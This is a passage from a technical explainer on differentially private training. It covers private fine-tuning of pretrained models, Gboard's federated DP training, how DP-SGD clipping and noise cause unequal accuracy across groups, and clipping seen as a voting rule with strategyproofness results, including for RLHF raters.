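However, they object to calling such a model private, because the pretraining data gets "absolutely no privacy". People may have posted that data for another purpose, or someone else may have posted it without asking them. If the model reveals a phone number from its pretraining data, a small ε for the fine-tuning data is no help. The same objection applies to limits on influence, because clipping gradients during fine-tuning does not cap the influence of a person whose writing fills much of the pretraining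 data.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that the usual tests show how well public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning works on sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune on CIFAR-10, but every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so high accuracy may reflect what the model learned from public data rather than from private data. Medical images are less common on the web, and one large web-trained model did only slightly better than chance on a medical test without further training.

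Later experiments with text support this concern. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data was collected. The table shows the percentage of claims in the model's generated articles that the real articles supported.

| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
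| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

The AI articles described products that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. Private fine-tuning taught the model little or nothing about these products, but it did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge. This suggests that private fine-tuning is better at adapting existing knowledge than at adding new facts. However, the dataset had only about 20,000 articles, and a larger one would allow less noise for the same ε.

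Some developers now say openly that they aim to protect only the fine-tuning data. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk about fine-tuning Gemma models with the software used for VaultGemma, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) define the goal as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. Private pretraining also protects the pretraining data, but VaultGemma's scores show how much it can reduce accuracy.

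### Do improved methods hold up?

Many papers report ways to recover accuracy by changing the network, the clipping or the training settings. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, tested 11 such methods for classifying images. Their results were consistent with the original papers for all 11. When the researchers changed the dataset or the type of network, only seven methods fully delivered the reported improvements.

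Privacy noise makes results vary more between runs, so a lucky run can look like a better method. Some of the papers that proposed the less reliable methods had reported only one run or tested on few tasks. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend repeating each experiment and using a statistical test to compare the new method with its baseline.

Repeated runs take a lot of computing time, though, because DP-SGD has to clip every example's gradient separately. Bao and Bindschaedler cite estimates that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training. The slowdown depends on the software and hardware, but it gives researchers a reason to run fewer tests even though private training needs more. The evidence for the newer clipping methods described earlier comes largely from their inventors' own experiments, so the reported gains deserve similar caution.

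### Private training in Google's keyboard

For years, Google has used private training in Gboard, its phone keyboard, for small models that predict the next word. The privacy unit is everything one device contributes, so the guarantee covers a person as long as they use only one device.

Gboard's training cannot rely on Poisson sampling, because phones take part only when they are charging, on Wi-Fi and otherwise available. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes using DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD that does not need random sampling. DP-FTRL still clips each device's update, but it correlates the noise across rounds so that some of it cancels out. The privacy guarantee depends on how many rounds a device can join and how far apart those rounds are.

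*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 such models by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10^-10. The ε for the model for Spanish in Spain fell from 8.9 in 2022 to 3.42 later. The models for Brazilian Portuguese and Latin American Spanish had the lowest ε, 0.994. Each training round for the Brazilian model combined updates from more than 12,000 devices, and no device could join more than two of the 2,000 rounds. Brazil has enough Gboard users to make this possible, but it is harder for a language with few speakers.

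*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model that learned from user data had a differential privacy guarantee. These models first train on public text and, more recently, on artificial conversations written by a larger language model. Using these conversations instead of ordinary web text improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% before private training began. Private training on real typing still improved the models significantly.

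In 2026, Google introduced a system that moves training from phones to its servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each phone encrypts its data before uploading it. Only programs on a published list can decrypt the data, and they run inside secure hardware meant to hide the data even from the operator. Outsiders can inspect the programs to check that they add the required noise.

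Since all the data arrives before training starts, the system can plan when to use each upload. For an English model after 5,000 rounds, the most rounds any one device could have joined fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between one device's rounds rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to meet the chosen privacy limit, instead of the 9.54 the old system would have needed.

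Daly and colleagues also compared a new English model with the one already in use, in a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same, but the new model had a much stronger privacy guarantee. Its ρ, the number for which the Rényi divergence at every order α is at most ρα, was 0.215, down from 0.641. With δ = 10^-10 and the tighter conversion from the accounting section, ε fell from about 7.8 to 4.3. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far, the largest model they have trained this way has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

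The new system also changes whose data enters training. The old system was more likely to select phones that were available more often or at unpopular times. Over 38 days, a Japanese model used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them nearly equally often. Most of the available phones that uploaded nothing had no suitable data.

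## Which groups lose accuracy

Researchers usually report the accuracy lost to private training as an average, but some groups can lose much more than the average. This difference between groups is called disparate impact. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show that DP-SGD has this effect on neural networks. They trained models with and without DP-SGD and compared their accuracy for each group.

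In one test, a model learned to classify the gender of faces from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces than for the lighter-skinned ones. Another model learned to classify tweets as positive or negative from 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private versions were almost perfect on Standard American English, but their accuracy dropped much more on African-American English than the ordinary version's did. In a third test, with 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour, the groups with low accuracy without differential privacy tended to lose the most accuracy with it.

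Small groups didn't always lose accuracy. Reptiles were a fairly small class in a set of wildlife photographs, but the private model still recognised them well. In a next-word prediction test on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, the private model did much better than the ordinary one for people with extremely small vocabularies. These people wrote mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder. The private model tended to guess very common words.

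To study the causes, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 6.2, it recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

### How clipping holds a group back

A model first learns what most of its training examples have in common, and the examples it still gets wrong keep producing long gradients. With only 500 images of the digit 8 in the data, a batch of 256 contains two or three of them, so the model learns them slowly. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of about 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. Clipping to length 1 therefore shrinks the 8s' gradients about ten times as much.

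In a simpler case, the clipping norm is 1 and the batch has ten examples. Eight are majority examples, each with the gradient (1, 0), and two are minority examples, each with the gradient (0, 4).

| | Majority's total | Minority's total | Sum | Angle between the sum and the majority's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | (8, 8) | 45° |
| After clipping | (8, 0) | (0, 2) | (8, 2) | 14° |

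Clipping doesn't change the majority's gradients, but it turns the sum towards them. For a small step with learning rate η, a group's average loss falls by about η times the dot product of the group's average gradient and the batch average. Clipping reduces this fall from 3.2η to 0.8η for the minority and leaves it at 0.8η for the majority.

In ordinary training, long gradients can partly make up for a group's small numbers and help it catch up. Clipping removes this advantage. If two of ten gradients come from the minority and all ten are clipped to the same length, the minority accounts for only a fifth of the total length. Hard examples tend to have a higher individual ε, so the people who lose accuracy may also get less privacy.

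Clipping seems to do more harm by changing the gradient's direction than by changing its length. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, separated these two effects by training without added noise on a set of digits with few 8s. The model recognised 93.5% of 8s when each batch gradient had its clipped length but original direction, and 84.1% when it had its clipped direction but original length. Accuracy on 2s differed less, at 99.0% and 96.8% respectively.

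Changing the learning rate can correct the length of an update but not its direction. The test may exaggerate the difference, however, because the updates with the clipped direction were longer than those in real DP-SGD.

### What noise adds

Noise is equally likely to point in any direction, but it hides a weak signal more than a strong one. In the batch of ten, noise with σ = 1 adds a random number of typical size 1 to each entry of (8, 2), which is an eighth of the majority's total and half of the minority's.

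Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise separately on the digits. Either one alone lowered accuracy on the 8s from 97% to 93%. Using both lowered it to 77%, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. They suggest that the 8s' gradients are long enough to stand out from the noise if they aren't clipped, and that even short gradients can adjust the parts of the model that other digits don't affect if there is no noise. DP-SGD uses both, so the gradients are short and the noise is about as large as they are.

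Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, derived separate formulas for the two effects. In a single step, clipping raises a group's expected loss mainly by

η · ⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩

where g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient over everyone, ḡ is that average after clipping, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. In the batch of ten, this is 2.4η for the minority and 0 for the majority. Noise raises a group's expected loss in proportion to

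η² · σ² · C² · Tr(H_a)

where Tr(H_a) measures how sharply the group's loss curves when the parameters change. The noise term dominates when C is large, and the clipping term dominates when C is small. Changing C therefore trades one source of disparity for the other.

The curvature is greatest for examples near the decision boundary, where the model is unsure of the answer. For a simple linear classifier with input x and predicted probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals

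‖x‖² · (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …)

With two classes, the bracket is 0.5 when the model assigns each a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 when it assigns one of them 99%. For two inputs of the same length, noise therefore raises the loss about 25 times as much in the 50% case as in the 99% case.

Esipova and colleagues consider the change in direction the main cause of disparate impact, since errors from noise tend to cancel out over many steps. But the results for the 8s suggest that noise still matters a lot once clipping has weakened a group's signal, because a private run must stop before all the noise cancels.

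### Large groups can lose more

A group can lose accuracy even when it is in the majority. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, trained models on two census datasets, with ε between about 2.7 and 3.3. One model predicted income from the Adult dataset, and the others used Dutch data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost.

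| Dataset | Group | Examples | Accuracy without privacy | Loss with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 |
| Dutch | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 |
| Dutch | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | 8.6 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | 24.0 |

In the Adult data, men were the majority and lost more accuracy than women. In the original Dutch data, the groups were almost the same size, but men lost over three times as much accuracy as women, even though the model trained without privacy was more accurate for men. Men had longer gradients during private training in both datasets. Women lost more accuracy than men when the number of Dutch women was reduced to 10,000, so group size matters too.

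Proofs about which group will lose more are still limited. Tran and colleagues proved that clipping must hurt one group more if its gradients are long enough, but their condition is very hard to meet. With the group sizes and clipping norm in the batch of ten, the minority's gradients would have to be about 26 times as long as the majority's, although clipping already turns the sum by 31 degrees at a ratio of four. Esipova and colleagues derived a tighter condition based on how far clipping turns the update away from each group's gradient. Both proofs assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

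Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, avoid this assumption by analysing one specific small network. In their model of the data, each image has one patch with a feature that identifies its class and another patch of random noise. Some features are common and others are rare. They prove an upper limit on each group's test loss, including an error from privacy noise that remains however long training lasts. This error is proportional to

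1 / (γ · Λ · F)

The three factors are:

- γ, the group's share of the data
- F, the strength of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise
- Λ, the clipping norm divided by the sum of the feature's strength and the typical length of the random patch

Halving any one of these factors doubles the error term if the others stay fixed. Accuracy can therefore differ between groups because of imbalanced data, unequal features or clipping.

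A stronger feature raises F but lowers Λ, because it also makes the gradient longer. In the formula, the gain in F always outweighs the loss in Λ. In this model, a strong, useful feature therefore helps a group even though it lengthens the gradient, but extra length from irrelevant detail harms the group.

The experiments fit the theory but don't separate its causes well. On artificial data, groups with stronger features had lower losses, and the gaps widened as noise increased, but the group with the strongest feature was also the largest. On real digits at ε = 3, the private model's mistakes were more often on badly written examples, so disparities can also occur within a class. Accuracy fell from 97% to 86% when Xu and Chen shrank the digits and filled most of each image with padding, though smaller digits would be harder to read even without privacy.

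Public pretraining may help a group less when its data looks unlike the public data. Xu and Chen privately fine-tuned a pretrained network on photographs and reached 91% accuracy, but only 37% when they rotated the photographs by 67.5 degrees. This evidence is indirect because rotation is an artificial change.

### Can better tuning remove the gap?

Training settings can have a large effect on disparate impact. Xu and colleagues repeated Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment with 500 images of the digit 8, using the same clipping norm, noise multiplier, batch size and number of passes, but a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Their private model recognised only 25% of 8s, compared with 77% in the original experiment. The learning rate may not explain the whole difference, but a lack of tuning can make DP-SGD look much worse than it has to.

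De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that disparate impact was mainly due to poor tuning. Earlier studies had often run DP-SGD with settings chosen for ordinary training. When de Oliveira's team tuned the settings for private training instead, private models were not necessarily less fair than ordinary ones. The team measured performance by AUC-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, whereas most earlier studies had used accuracy.

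Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) re-examined these results in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. Untuned private training had significantly widened the AUC-ROC gap between groups in only two of de Oliveira's five datasets, so there was little for tuning to correct in the other three. Tuning helped in some cases, including one of the income datasets, but did not narrow the AUC-ROC gap on the Adult data.

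Demelius and colleagues then ran their own tests at ε = 5. They used four tabular datasets, on income, bar exams, rearrests and employment, and two image datasets, one of celebrity photographs and one of digits with few 8s. They tried up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, activation function, optimiser and clipping norm. The table shows how many of the six datasets had each result. AUC-PR is similar to AUC-ROC but focuses on how well a model finds the positive cases.

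| Gap between groups in | DP-SGD widened it | Tuning narrowed it | Tuning removed the effect of DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AUC-ROC | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AUC-PR | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets, but it removed the effect of DP-SGD by all three measures only on the rearrest data. On the employment data, it didn't improve any measure of fairness. Tuning the clipping norm alone didn't reliably help either. Further comparisons of error rates, precision and how often each group received a positive prediction showed no consistent pattern, so a developer who checks only one measure could miss a disparity in another.

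De Oliveira's conclusion therefore holds only for some datasets and measures. Tuning for private training is still worthwhile because, among the private models, more accurate ones usually had smaller accuracy gaps. Models with similar accuracy tended to have similar gaps, so choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would have gained little. The ε of 5 doesn't include the privacy loss from comparing hundreds of runs.

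### Group-specific and global clipping

Xu and colleagues proposed giving each group its own clipping norm. At each step, the clipping norm for group k is

C_k = C₀ · (1 + r_k / r)

where C₀ is a base value, r_k is the fraction of the group's gradients that are longer than C₀, and r is the same fraction for the whole batch. If 80% of a group's gradients exceed C₀ and the overall figure is 40%, the group's clipping norm is three times C₀. The noise has to match the largest clipping norm of any group.

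The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the digits with few 8s. All the private methods have an ε of 6.55.

| Method | 2s | 8s | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Weighting groups by size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Group-specific clipping, C₀ = 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

Raising C to 5 prevented most of the accuracy loss and gave the best overall accuracy, but left a gap of 9.5 points. Group-specific clipping reduced the gap to 1.5 points but lowered overall accuracy by half a point. Giving more weight to smaller groups made the losses equal. Compared with DP-SGD at C = 1, it cut the loss on 8s by 53 points, but more than doubled the loss on 2s and lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. This weighting had no effect on the Adult data, where group size wasn't the main problem. On the original Dutch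 data, group-specific clipping cut men's loss from 15.3 points to 1.6 and women's from 4.7 to 0.9.

The method estimates the fractions r_k privately, which uses only about 0.01 of ε. A more serious drawback is that the developer must know each person's group. The method also deliberately allows some people more influence than others. The stated ε covers everyone because the noise is scaled to the largest clipping norm, but groups with smaller clipping norms get stronger privacy.

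Global adaptive clipping, which Esipova and colleagues recommend, doesn't need group labels. It scales all gradients by the same factor, so the sum keeps its direction. In the batch of ten, dividing every gradient by four gives a sum of (2, 2) and restores the 45-degree angle. But this scaling can make the majority's signal much weaker relative to the noise. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise is half as large as each group's total, compared with an eighth of the majority's total under ordinary clipping.

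Global adaptive clipping gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups in its inventors' tests on four datasets, but those tests used fixed training settings. When Demelius and colleagues tuned both the method and ordinary DP-SGD, it narrowed the accuracy gap relative to DP-SGD on only two of six datasets. It improved overall accuracy on three and rarely did any harm, so they consider it a reasonable alternative but not a reliable solution.

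Adaptive clipping needs a noisy count of long gradients at each step, but this count adds little privacy loss. Zhao and colleagues use a noise multiplier for the count ten times as large as the one for the gradients. By their formula for combining the two, adding about 0.5% more noise to the gradients keeps the same privacy guarantee.

### Keeping the clipping norm from collapsing

Adaptive clipping can hurt minorities if it makes the clipping norm too small. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the average of a set of points, 60% of which are 0 and 40% of which are 1. The correct answer is 0.4. With a fixed clipping norm C below 0.6, the estimate m settles where the two groups' pushes balance:

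0.6 · m = 0.4 · C

With C = 0.5 the estimate is 0.33, and with C = 0.1 it is 0.07. As C approaches 0, so does the estimate, as in a majority vote.

An adaptive method can cause this collapse by itself. As the estimate moves towards 0, the majority's gradients get shorter, so the method lowers C. The lower C moves the estimate even closer to 0, which shortens the majority's gradients again.

Zhao and colleagues propose a lower limit on C that stops this cycle. They tested it on digits with few 8s and on pictures of clothing, where the classes are equal in size but shirts, coats and pullovers are easy to confuse. Accuracy on the worst class was over 10 percentage points higher than with adaptive clipping without the limit, 7 points higher than with automatic clipping and 5 points higher than with a constant clipping norm. On the census data, the method generally did as well as the alternatives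 or slightly better for both men and women.

These gains came with little or no loss of average accuracy across classes, and the method doesn't need group labels. Its main drawback is an extra setting to tune. When Zhao and colleagues included the privacy loss from tuning in the total ε, the method still did well at moderate and high values of ε. Its advantage was less consistent at low values, partly because they allow only a few tuning trials. Fixing the lower limit at 0.1 avoided the extra tuning and worked almost as well.

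### Smooth clipping

Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, combine an adaptive clipping norm with a smoother form of clipping. They replace each gradient g with

g · tanh(C / ‖g‖)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The result is always shorter than C, so this step needs no additional privacy budget. The adaptive clipping norm still requires a noisy count.

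The method is meant to preserve differences in length between long gradients, which ordinary clipping removes, but its formula does so only to a limited extent. With C = 1, it shortens gradients of length 20 and 1,000 to 0.999 and almost exactly 1. It has a larger effect on gradients whose length is close to C, shrinking a gradient of length 1 to 0.76. In the batch of ten, smooth clipping gives a sum of about (6.1, 2.0), which is 18 degrees from the majority's gradient, compared with 14 degrees under ordinary clipping.

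Soleymani and colleagues tested SoftAdaClip on hospital notes, intensive-care records and the Adult dataset at ε = 8. It reduced the gap in loss between groups by up to 87% compared with DP-SGD and up to 48% compared with ordinary adaptive clipping. It had the smallest gap in seven of nine comparisons, and its accuracy was never more than 1% below ordinary adaptive clipping's. Smooth clipping with a fixed C did not reliably narrow the gaps, so the adaptive clipping norm appears to be essential. For a small network trained on the Adult dataset, SoftAdaClip raised the overall loss until the researchers lowered the starting value of C.

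A smaller gap doesn't always mean that the disadvantaged group is better off. Soleymani and colleagues compared SoftAdaClip with the published results for global adaptive clipping on the Adult data:

| Method | Women's loss | Men's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global adaptive clipping | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| SoftAdaClip | 0.364 | 0.532 | 0.168 |

SoftAdaClip's smaller gap between women and men is presented as an advantage, but both groups had lower loss with the method that had the larger gap. SoftAdaClip's loss was about twice as high for women and over a third higher for men. These results come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough.

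## Whether equal caps give equal votes

Clipping works like a voting rule. Each example's gradient pulls on the model's parameters, and training tends to settle where the pulls balance. The clipping norm limits how hard each one can pull. This limit is the same for everyone, but people can still have very unequal influence on the result.

### Five people and one number

Suppose five people have to agree on a number x, and their preferred values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100. If each person's loss is half the squared distance from x to their value, the length of their gradient equals the distance, so each person pulls harder the farther x is from their value. The pulls balance at the mean, 21.2, which is far from all five preferred values.

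With a clipping norm of 10, x settles at 4. There, the first four people pull down with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, and clipping reduces the fifth person's upward pull from 96 to 10. If everyone instead pulls with a strength of 1, regardless of distance, x settles at the median, 2, with two people pulling each way.

Lowering the clipping norm moves the result from the mean to the median:

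| Clipping norm | Result |
|---|---|
| 78.8 or more | 21.2 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 2 or less | 2 |

Random sampling doesn't change this balance on average, because everyone has the same chance of being sampled at each step. Noise makes x fluctuate around the balance point.

Removing a person and letting x settle again shows how much influence they have. The table lists how far x moves. With four people and equal pulls, the pulls balance at any number between the two middle values, so the last column uses the midpoint.

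| Person removed | No clipping | Clipping norm of 10 | Equal pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Clipping reduces everyone's influence, cutting the fifth person's from 19.7 to 2.5, but it raises the ratio between the largest and smallest influence from 4.3 to 7.5. This happens because clipping brings the result close to what the first four people want, so they pull on it only weakly, while the fifth still pulls as hard as the cap allows. At the residents' meeting, by contrast, the cap on speaking time made people's shares more equal as a side effect.

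Equal pulls give four of the five people the same influence. The person who wanted 2 has none by this measure, even though the result is exactly what they wanted.

### What clipped training aims for

The mean minimises the total squared distance to people's values, while the median minimises the total distance. As Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024) explain in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, squaring gives large distances much more weight, so a single bad value can move the mean any distance. About half of the values have to be bad before they can do the same to the median.

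Clipped pulls minimise a mixture of the two, known as the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small distances and in proportion to large ones. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) describes how this works when a model predicts a number from a list of inputs. A record's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its inputs, so clipping starts when the error exceeds

C / ‖x‖

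where ‖x‖ is the length of the list of inputs. With C = 10, clipping starts at an error of 5 for a person whose inputs have length 2, and at an error of 0.5 for one whose inputs have length 20. The cap on gradients is equal, but the model has to be much further wrong about the first person before the cap limits their pull.

*When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) shows that clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any function, so for most models clipped training doesn't minimise any loss. Linear regression is among the exceptions. Training may still settle where the clipped gradients cancel out, but that point need not be the best compromise by any fixed measure of how unhappy people are.

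Some forms of clipping estimate the median gradient across training steps, though not the median of people's preferences. Schaipp and colleagues study methods that do this by keeping a running estimate of the gradient and moving it towards each new gradient by a clipped amount. Ordinary clipping corresponds to resetting the estimate to zero before every step.

### One vote with a unit force

In more than one dimension, the median generalises to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's preferred points. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) show that if everyone pulls this point towards their preferred point with the same strength, the pulls cancel out. They call this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". The video-rating platform Tournesol draws on the same principle, according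 to Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) in *Solidago*.

The strength of people's pulls also affects whether they gain by lying. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to the value they want by misreporting that value. Among the five people, the one who wants 3 can get exactly 3 from the mean by reporting −88. With a clipping norm of 10, reporting −1 gives the same result. Lying doesn't help this person under the median, because any report of 2 or more leaves the result at 2 and any lower report moves it further from 3.

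The geometric median loses this property in two or more dimensions. Suppose one of three voters is extremely far from the other two. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. One of the nearer voters can use this to bring the result about 13% closer to their preferred point by reporting a different point. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in some arrangements the relative gain from lying can be arbitrarily large. A minority of colluding voters still can't move the result wherever they want, which they could do with the mean.

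With many voters, the gain usually has a limit, which depends on how stretched the distribution of preferred points is. The theorem assumes that these points are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. If most of them lie near a line, other people's pulls barely change direction when the result moves along the line, so they offer little resistance. The pulls change direction much more when the result moves across it.

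Let Λ be the ratio of the strongest resistance to the weakest. At Λ = 4, one person's unit pull moves the result four times as far in the direction of least resistance as in the direction of most. The theorem's limit on how much further an honest voter can end up from their preferred point, compared with a liar, lies between

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1

This is zero if resistance is the same in every direction, and between 25% and 300% at Λ = 4. In a simulation with half a million votes in two dimensions, a group with 1% of the voting power gained more from lying as the votes became more stretched.

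El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could start a vicious cycle. Voters gain by exaggerating their position on the most polarised issue, which makes that issue look even more polarised and increases the incentive to exaggerate. They propose weakening everyone's influence along polarised directions, but leave open how to find the right adjustment.

A simpler rule takes the median separately for each dimension. It is harder to manipulate by lying than the geometric median, but it can give absurd results. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, whereas the geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

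These results assume that everyone has a preferred point and wants the outcome to be close to it. People whose writing is in the training data haven't chosen a preferred set of parameters, and their gradients may pull the model in a direction they would dislike.

### A limit on what one voter can change

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, limit influence on the result directly. They study platforms where many people score a large number of items but each item gets few scores. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if, for every possible set of votes and every voter,

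|result with the voter − result without the voter| ≤ L

A group of k attackers can then move any item's score by at most kL.

The mean and the median both fail this test. Suppose 100 people vote 0 and 100 vote 50, and ties go to the value closest to zero. The median is 0, but one more vote for 50 changes it to 50. The median resists outliers, but a single ordinary voter can move it a long way when opinion is evenly divided.

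The solution in *Robust Sparse Voting* is to choose the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − v| over all votes v

The first term pulls the result towards zero with a strength of z/L, like a spring. Each voter pulls with a strength of 1, so adding or removing a voter can move the result by at most L. With L = 1, the extra vote for 50 moves the result from 0 to 1.

The drawback is that small groups have little influence even when nobody disagrees with them. With L = 1, one voter who scores an item 10 raises its result only to 1, and it takes ten such voters to reach 10. The limit is deliberate, since an attacker may be the only person who has scored an obscure item.

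Allouah and colleagues also propose a clipped mean whose clipping range widens as more people vote, so with enough voters it can limit influence without changing the average. If all the scores lie between −10 and 10 and L is 1, it equals the ordinary mean once 80 people have voted. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, their full voting system with L = 0.1 was more robust to malicious voters than it was without a limit, and lost only a little accuracy when everyone was honest.

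Lipschitz resilience and differential privacy both compare results with and without one person. Lipschitz resilience guarantees a limit on the size of the change, but it doesn't hide the change. An observer who knows the other 200 votes can tell from a result of 1 that the extra person voted. Differential privacy makes the change hard to detect by limiting how much one person can alter the probabilities of outcomes, but it doesn't limit the distance between those outcomes.

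Adding noise with an average size of L/ε to a score turns the first kind of limit into the second, as it did for the count of yeses. Somebody who only wants to stop one voter from dominating doesn't need that noise.

Allouah and colleagues state this ε for all the published scores together, but the noise is only large enough to cover the change in one score. By simple composition, the total ε for a voter who can affect 300 scores could be up to 300 times as large.

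DP-SGD's clipping norm puts a limit of this kind on each step's sum of gradients. This doesn't usefully limit the distance between finished models, as the example of two training runs drifting apart showed. DP-SGD's main guarantee for the finished model is about detectability.

### Voting on what a model should prefer

Incentives to lie matter more when raters know their answers will shape a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who may misreport their preferences to get the model they want. Each rater has a list of weights for how much they value different features of an answer, and the aim is to maximise the average reward across raters.

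In one of their examples, two raters care about different features, and the model can give answer A or answer B:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

The first rater values only the first feature, and the second rater values only the second. If both are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model gives A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the two raters' weights on the second feature cancel out and the model gives B. The first rater's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

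Their proposed method is based on medians:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Choose the model behaviour whose reward is highest under the least favourable medians in that range.

Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, a rater can gain at most

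κ√(d/n)

by lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours well. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The remaining incentive to lie comes from errors in estimating the weights.

Full protection against lying can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any completely strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or 10% with ten raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Their own method avoids the worst case by allowing a small gain from lying and by assuming that the model can adjust every feature independently, which turns one complicated vote into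 many simple ones.

The method's loss of average reward compared with the best possible behaviour is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term shrinks as more raters join, but the second grows unless the number of comparisons per rater rises faster than k².

The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of raters grows, which doesn't always happen. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike humour, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 1. The median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34, however many raters there are. The median rule makes the model serious, even though a funny model would have a higher average reward.

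*Strategyproof Learning* (2021) avoids part of the conflict by training a personal model for each user alongside a shared one. It proves a limit on how much a user can gain by lying when there are many users, and tests the method by fine-tuning language models on tweets. Personal models reduce how much people have to agree on, but don't determine whose preferences shape the shared model.

### When equal force leaves a minority with nothing

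Suppose six people want a value to be 0 and four want it to be 10. If everyone pulls equally hard, the result is 0, because six people pull down and only four pull up at every point between the two values. The mean is 4. With a clipping norm of 3, the result is 2, where six pulls of 2 balance four pulls of 3. Zhao and colleagues used the same split to show how a shrinking clipping norm can turn an average into a majority vote.

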